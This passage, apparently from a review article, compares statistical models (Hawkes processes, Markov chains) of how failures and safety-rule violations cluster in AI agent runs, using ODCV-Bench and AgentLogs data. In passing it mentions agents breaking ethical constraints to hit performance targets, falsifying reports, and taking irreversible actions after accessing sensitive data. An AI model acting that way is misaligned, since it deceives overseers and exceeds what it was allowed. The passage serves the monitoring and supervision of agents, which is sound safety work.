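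Measuring time in minutes creates a further problem, because the sessions include idle time. Suppose an agent alternates between 20 minutes of work and 60 minutes of waiting, and makes errors independently at a rate of 0.05 per minute while working. Its average error rate over the session is 0.0125 per minute, but the expected rate one minute after an error is 0.0475, nearly four times as high, because the agent is probably still working. In a Hawkes model, that increase would appear as an effect of the earlier error. The baseline accounts for the session's age but not for whether the agent is working. The researchers list changes in activity as a possible cause of clustering.

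### Failed tool calls in ODCV-Bench

The other dataset avoids idle time by counting decisions. It comes from ODCV-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents break ethical and other constraints to reach performance targets. Yan and colleagues modeled execution failures instead of those breaches. An execution failure is, for example, a call that lacks a required argument, names an unknown tool or needs a program that isn't installed. In one case, an agent called the command line without giving it a command. An agent could falsify a report without causing any such failure, so this fit does not show whether one breach of a constraint leads to another. The benchmark's severity scores apply to whole runs, and the researchers did not convert them into times of individual breaches.

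The 950 runs contain 9,017 decisions with tool calls, of which 270 failed. Adding history improved predictions by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions (90% interval 1.9 to 7.0) on combinations of language model and scenario that the researchers had left out of the fit. The total improvement was 38 nats, or about 0.14 nats per failure.

The fitted kernel is a sum of three exponentials. At a lag of d decisions, an earlier failure adds

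−0.029 × 0.135^(d−1) + 0.021 × 0.368^(d−1) + 0.083 × 0.513^(d−1)

to the intensity for each tool call. The negative term partly offsets the other two immediately after a failure, but the sum is positive at every lag:

| Decisions after the failure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All later decisions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added intensity per tool call | 0.075 | 0.046 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.170 |

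The last column is the total over every decision after the failure, including the five shown. Adding the three geometric series gives −0.034 + 0.033 + 0.171 = 0.170.

If the baseline intensity is 0.03 per call, close to the overall failure rate, a decision with one tool call normally has a 3% chance of failing, which rises to 10% directly after a failure. For a decision with four calls, the chance rises from 11% to 34%.

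Yan and colleagues warn that the coefficients are not branching ratios, so 0.17 does not mean that each failure triggers 0.17 others. The added intensity applies to each tool call, so the number of further failures depends on how many calls the agent makes before its run ends. The fitting method also shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Most importantly, a positive coefficient can reflect differences between runs as well as an effect of the earlier failure.

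The rapid fading is also partly built into the model, because the researchers fixed the decay rates in advance. Even the slowest term roughly halves with every decision, so the model cannot represent a lasting effect, such as that of a program staying unavailable for the rest of the run.

In the same paper's synthetic experiment, a supervision policy performed better when it received a fading record of past incidents. The simulator had self-excitation built in, so the result is no evidence that real agents have it.

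### Could differences between runs explain the ODCV result?

The scores suggest that differences in difficulty between combinations could explain at least part of the gain from including history. A model's advantage usually shrinks on data it wasn't fitted to, but here the gain from history grew, from 12 nats when the researchers fitted the models to all the data to 38 nats on the held-out combinations. The baseline predicts these new combinations much less well, and a failure early in a run can reveal that the combination is difficult. History then improves the forecast by supplying information the baseline lacks, whether or not one failure causes another.

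The number of failures per run is also consistent with differences between runs alone. Of the 950 runs, 159 contained at least one failure and 53 contained more than one. If every run had the same expected number of failures and failures were independent, those counts would be about 235 and 32, so failures cluster. But this clustering can arise without any failure triggering another if each run has its own constant failure rate. A gamma distribution of these rates allows for many safe runs and a few very risky ones. When fitted to the 270 failures and 159 affected runs, it predicts about 60 runs with more than one failure, slightly more than the 53 observed.

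The failure counts don't rule out excitation, since the order and spacing of failures might still favour it. Yan and colleagues' baseline allows for differences between language models, scenarios and prompts, but it doesn't give each run its own failure rate. A baseline that did, and that updated its estimate of the rate as the run proceeded, would be a much harder test for the history terms.

The same problem affects simpler statistics. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits to a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. A failed edit may have made the next attempt harder, but the same figures would arise if 9.5% of edits could never succeed and every attempt at the others had an 86% chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. Success would then be less common after a failure only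 because more of the remaining edits were impossible.

### What the studies compared

The tests of fit answer different questions, so their scores can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | Events | Compared with | Allowance for differences between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | Irreversible action after access to sensitive data and the network | Chains with longer memory; other monitors | Separate chain for each type of task |
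| *Measuring the Unmeasurable* | Success or fatal failure in simulated runs | Second-order chain | None in the fitted chain |
| Wang, Poskitt and colleagues | Breaches of traffic and household safety rules | Other monitors | Separate chain for each driving scenario |
| Yan and colleagues, AgentLogs | Errors in coding sessions | Same baseline without history | Project, language model and session age |
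| Yan and colleagues, ODCV-Bench | Failed tool calls | Same baseline without history | Language model, scenario, prompt and stage of the run |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* offers a check for differences that a fitted chain has missed. If repeated attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, the chance that two both succeed is the square of the chance that one does. If tasks differ in difficulty, both attempts succeed more often than that. The check also works for violations. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, 52% of runs contain a violation, so two independent runs would both contain one 27% of the time. For two runs of the same type of task, the figure is about 46%, even if we ignore differences between tasks of the same type. A single chain for all runs would miss this increase.

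None of these studies compares a Hawkes process with a Markov chain on the same violations. Cho and colleagues compare their state machines with the chain from Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, but both are Markov models. Yan and colleagues compare a self-exciting model with one that ignores history. A Markov chain with a hidden deviant state would also predict more errors after an error, so it might have achieved the same gain over that baseline.

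Comparing the models directly would require many runs with repeated violations, because the models often make similar predictions after a single violation. For example, the self-exciting agent with μ = 0.01, an initial jump of 0.16 and a decay rate of 0.2 has a 15.6% chance of another violation at the next step after one violation, and about a 26% chance after two in a row. A Markov chain in which only deviant agents break rules can also give a 15.6% chance after one violation, but that chance stays the same after a second because the second violation adds no information about the agent's state.

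If the chain is correct, each occasion when the agent has just broken a rule twice in a row provides an average of 0.03 nats of evidence for it. Reaching 3 nats, or odds of about 20 to 1, would take roughly 100 such occasions. The AgentLogs test set has only eight sessions with more than one error of any kind. Quiet periods and the time before the first violation would also provide evidence, but only if the researchers recorded every step and gave both models the same information about the task and the run.
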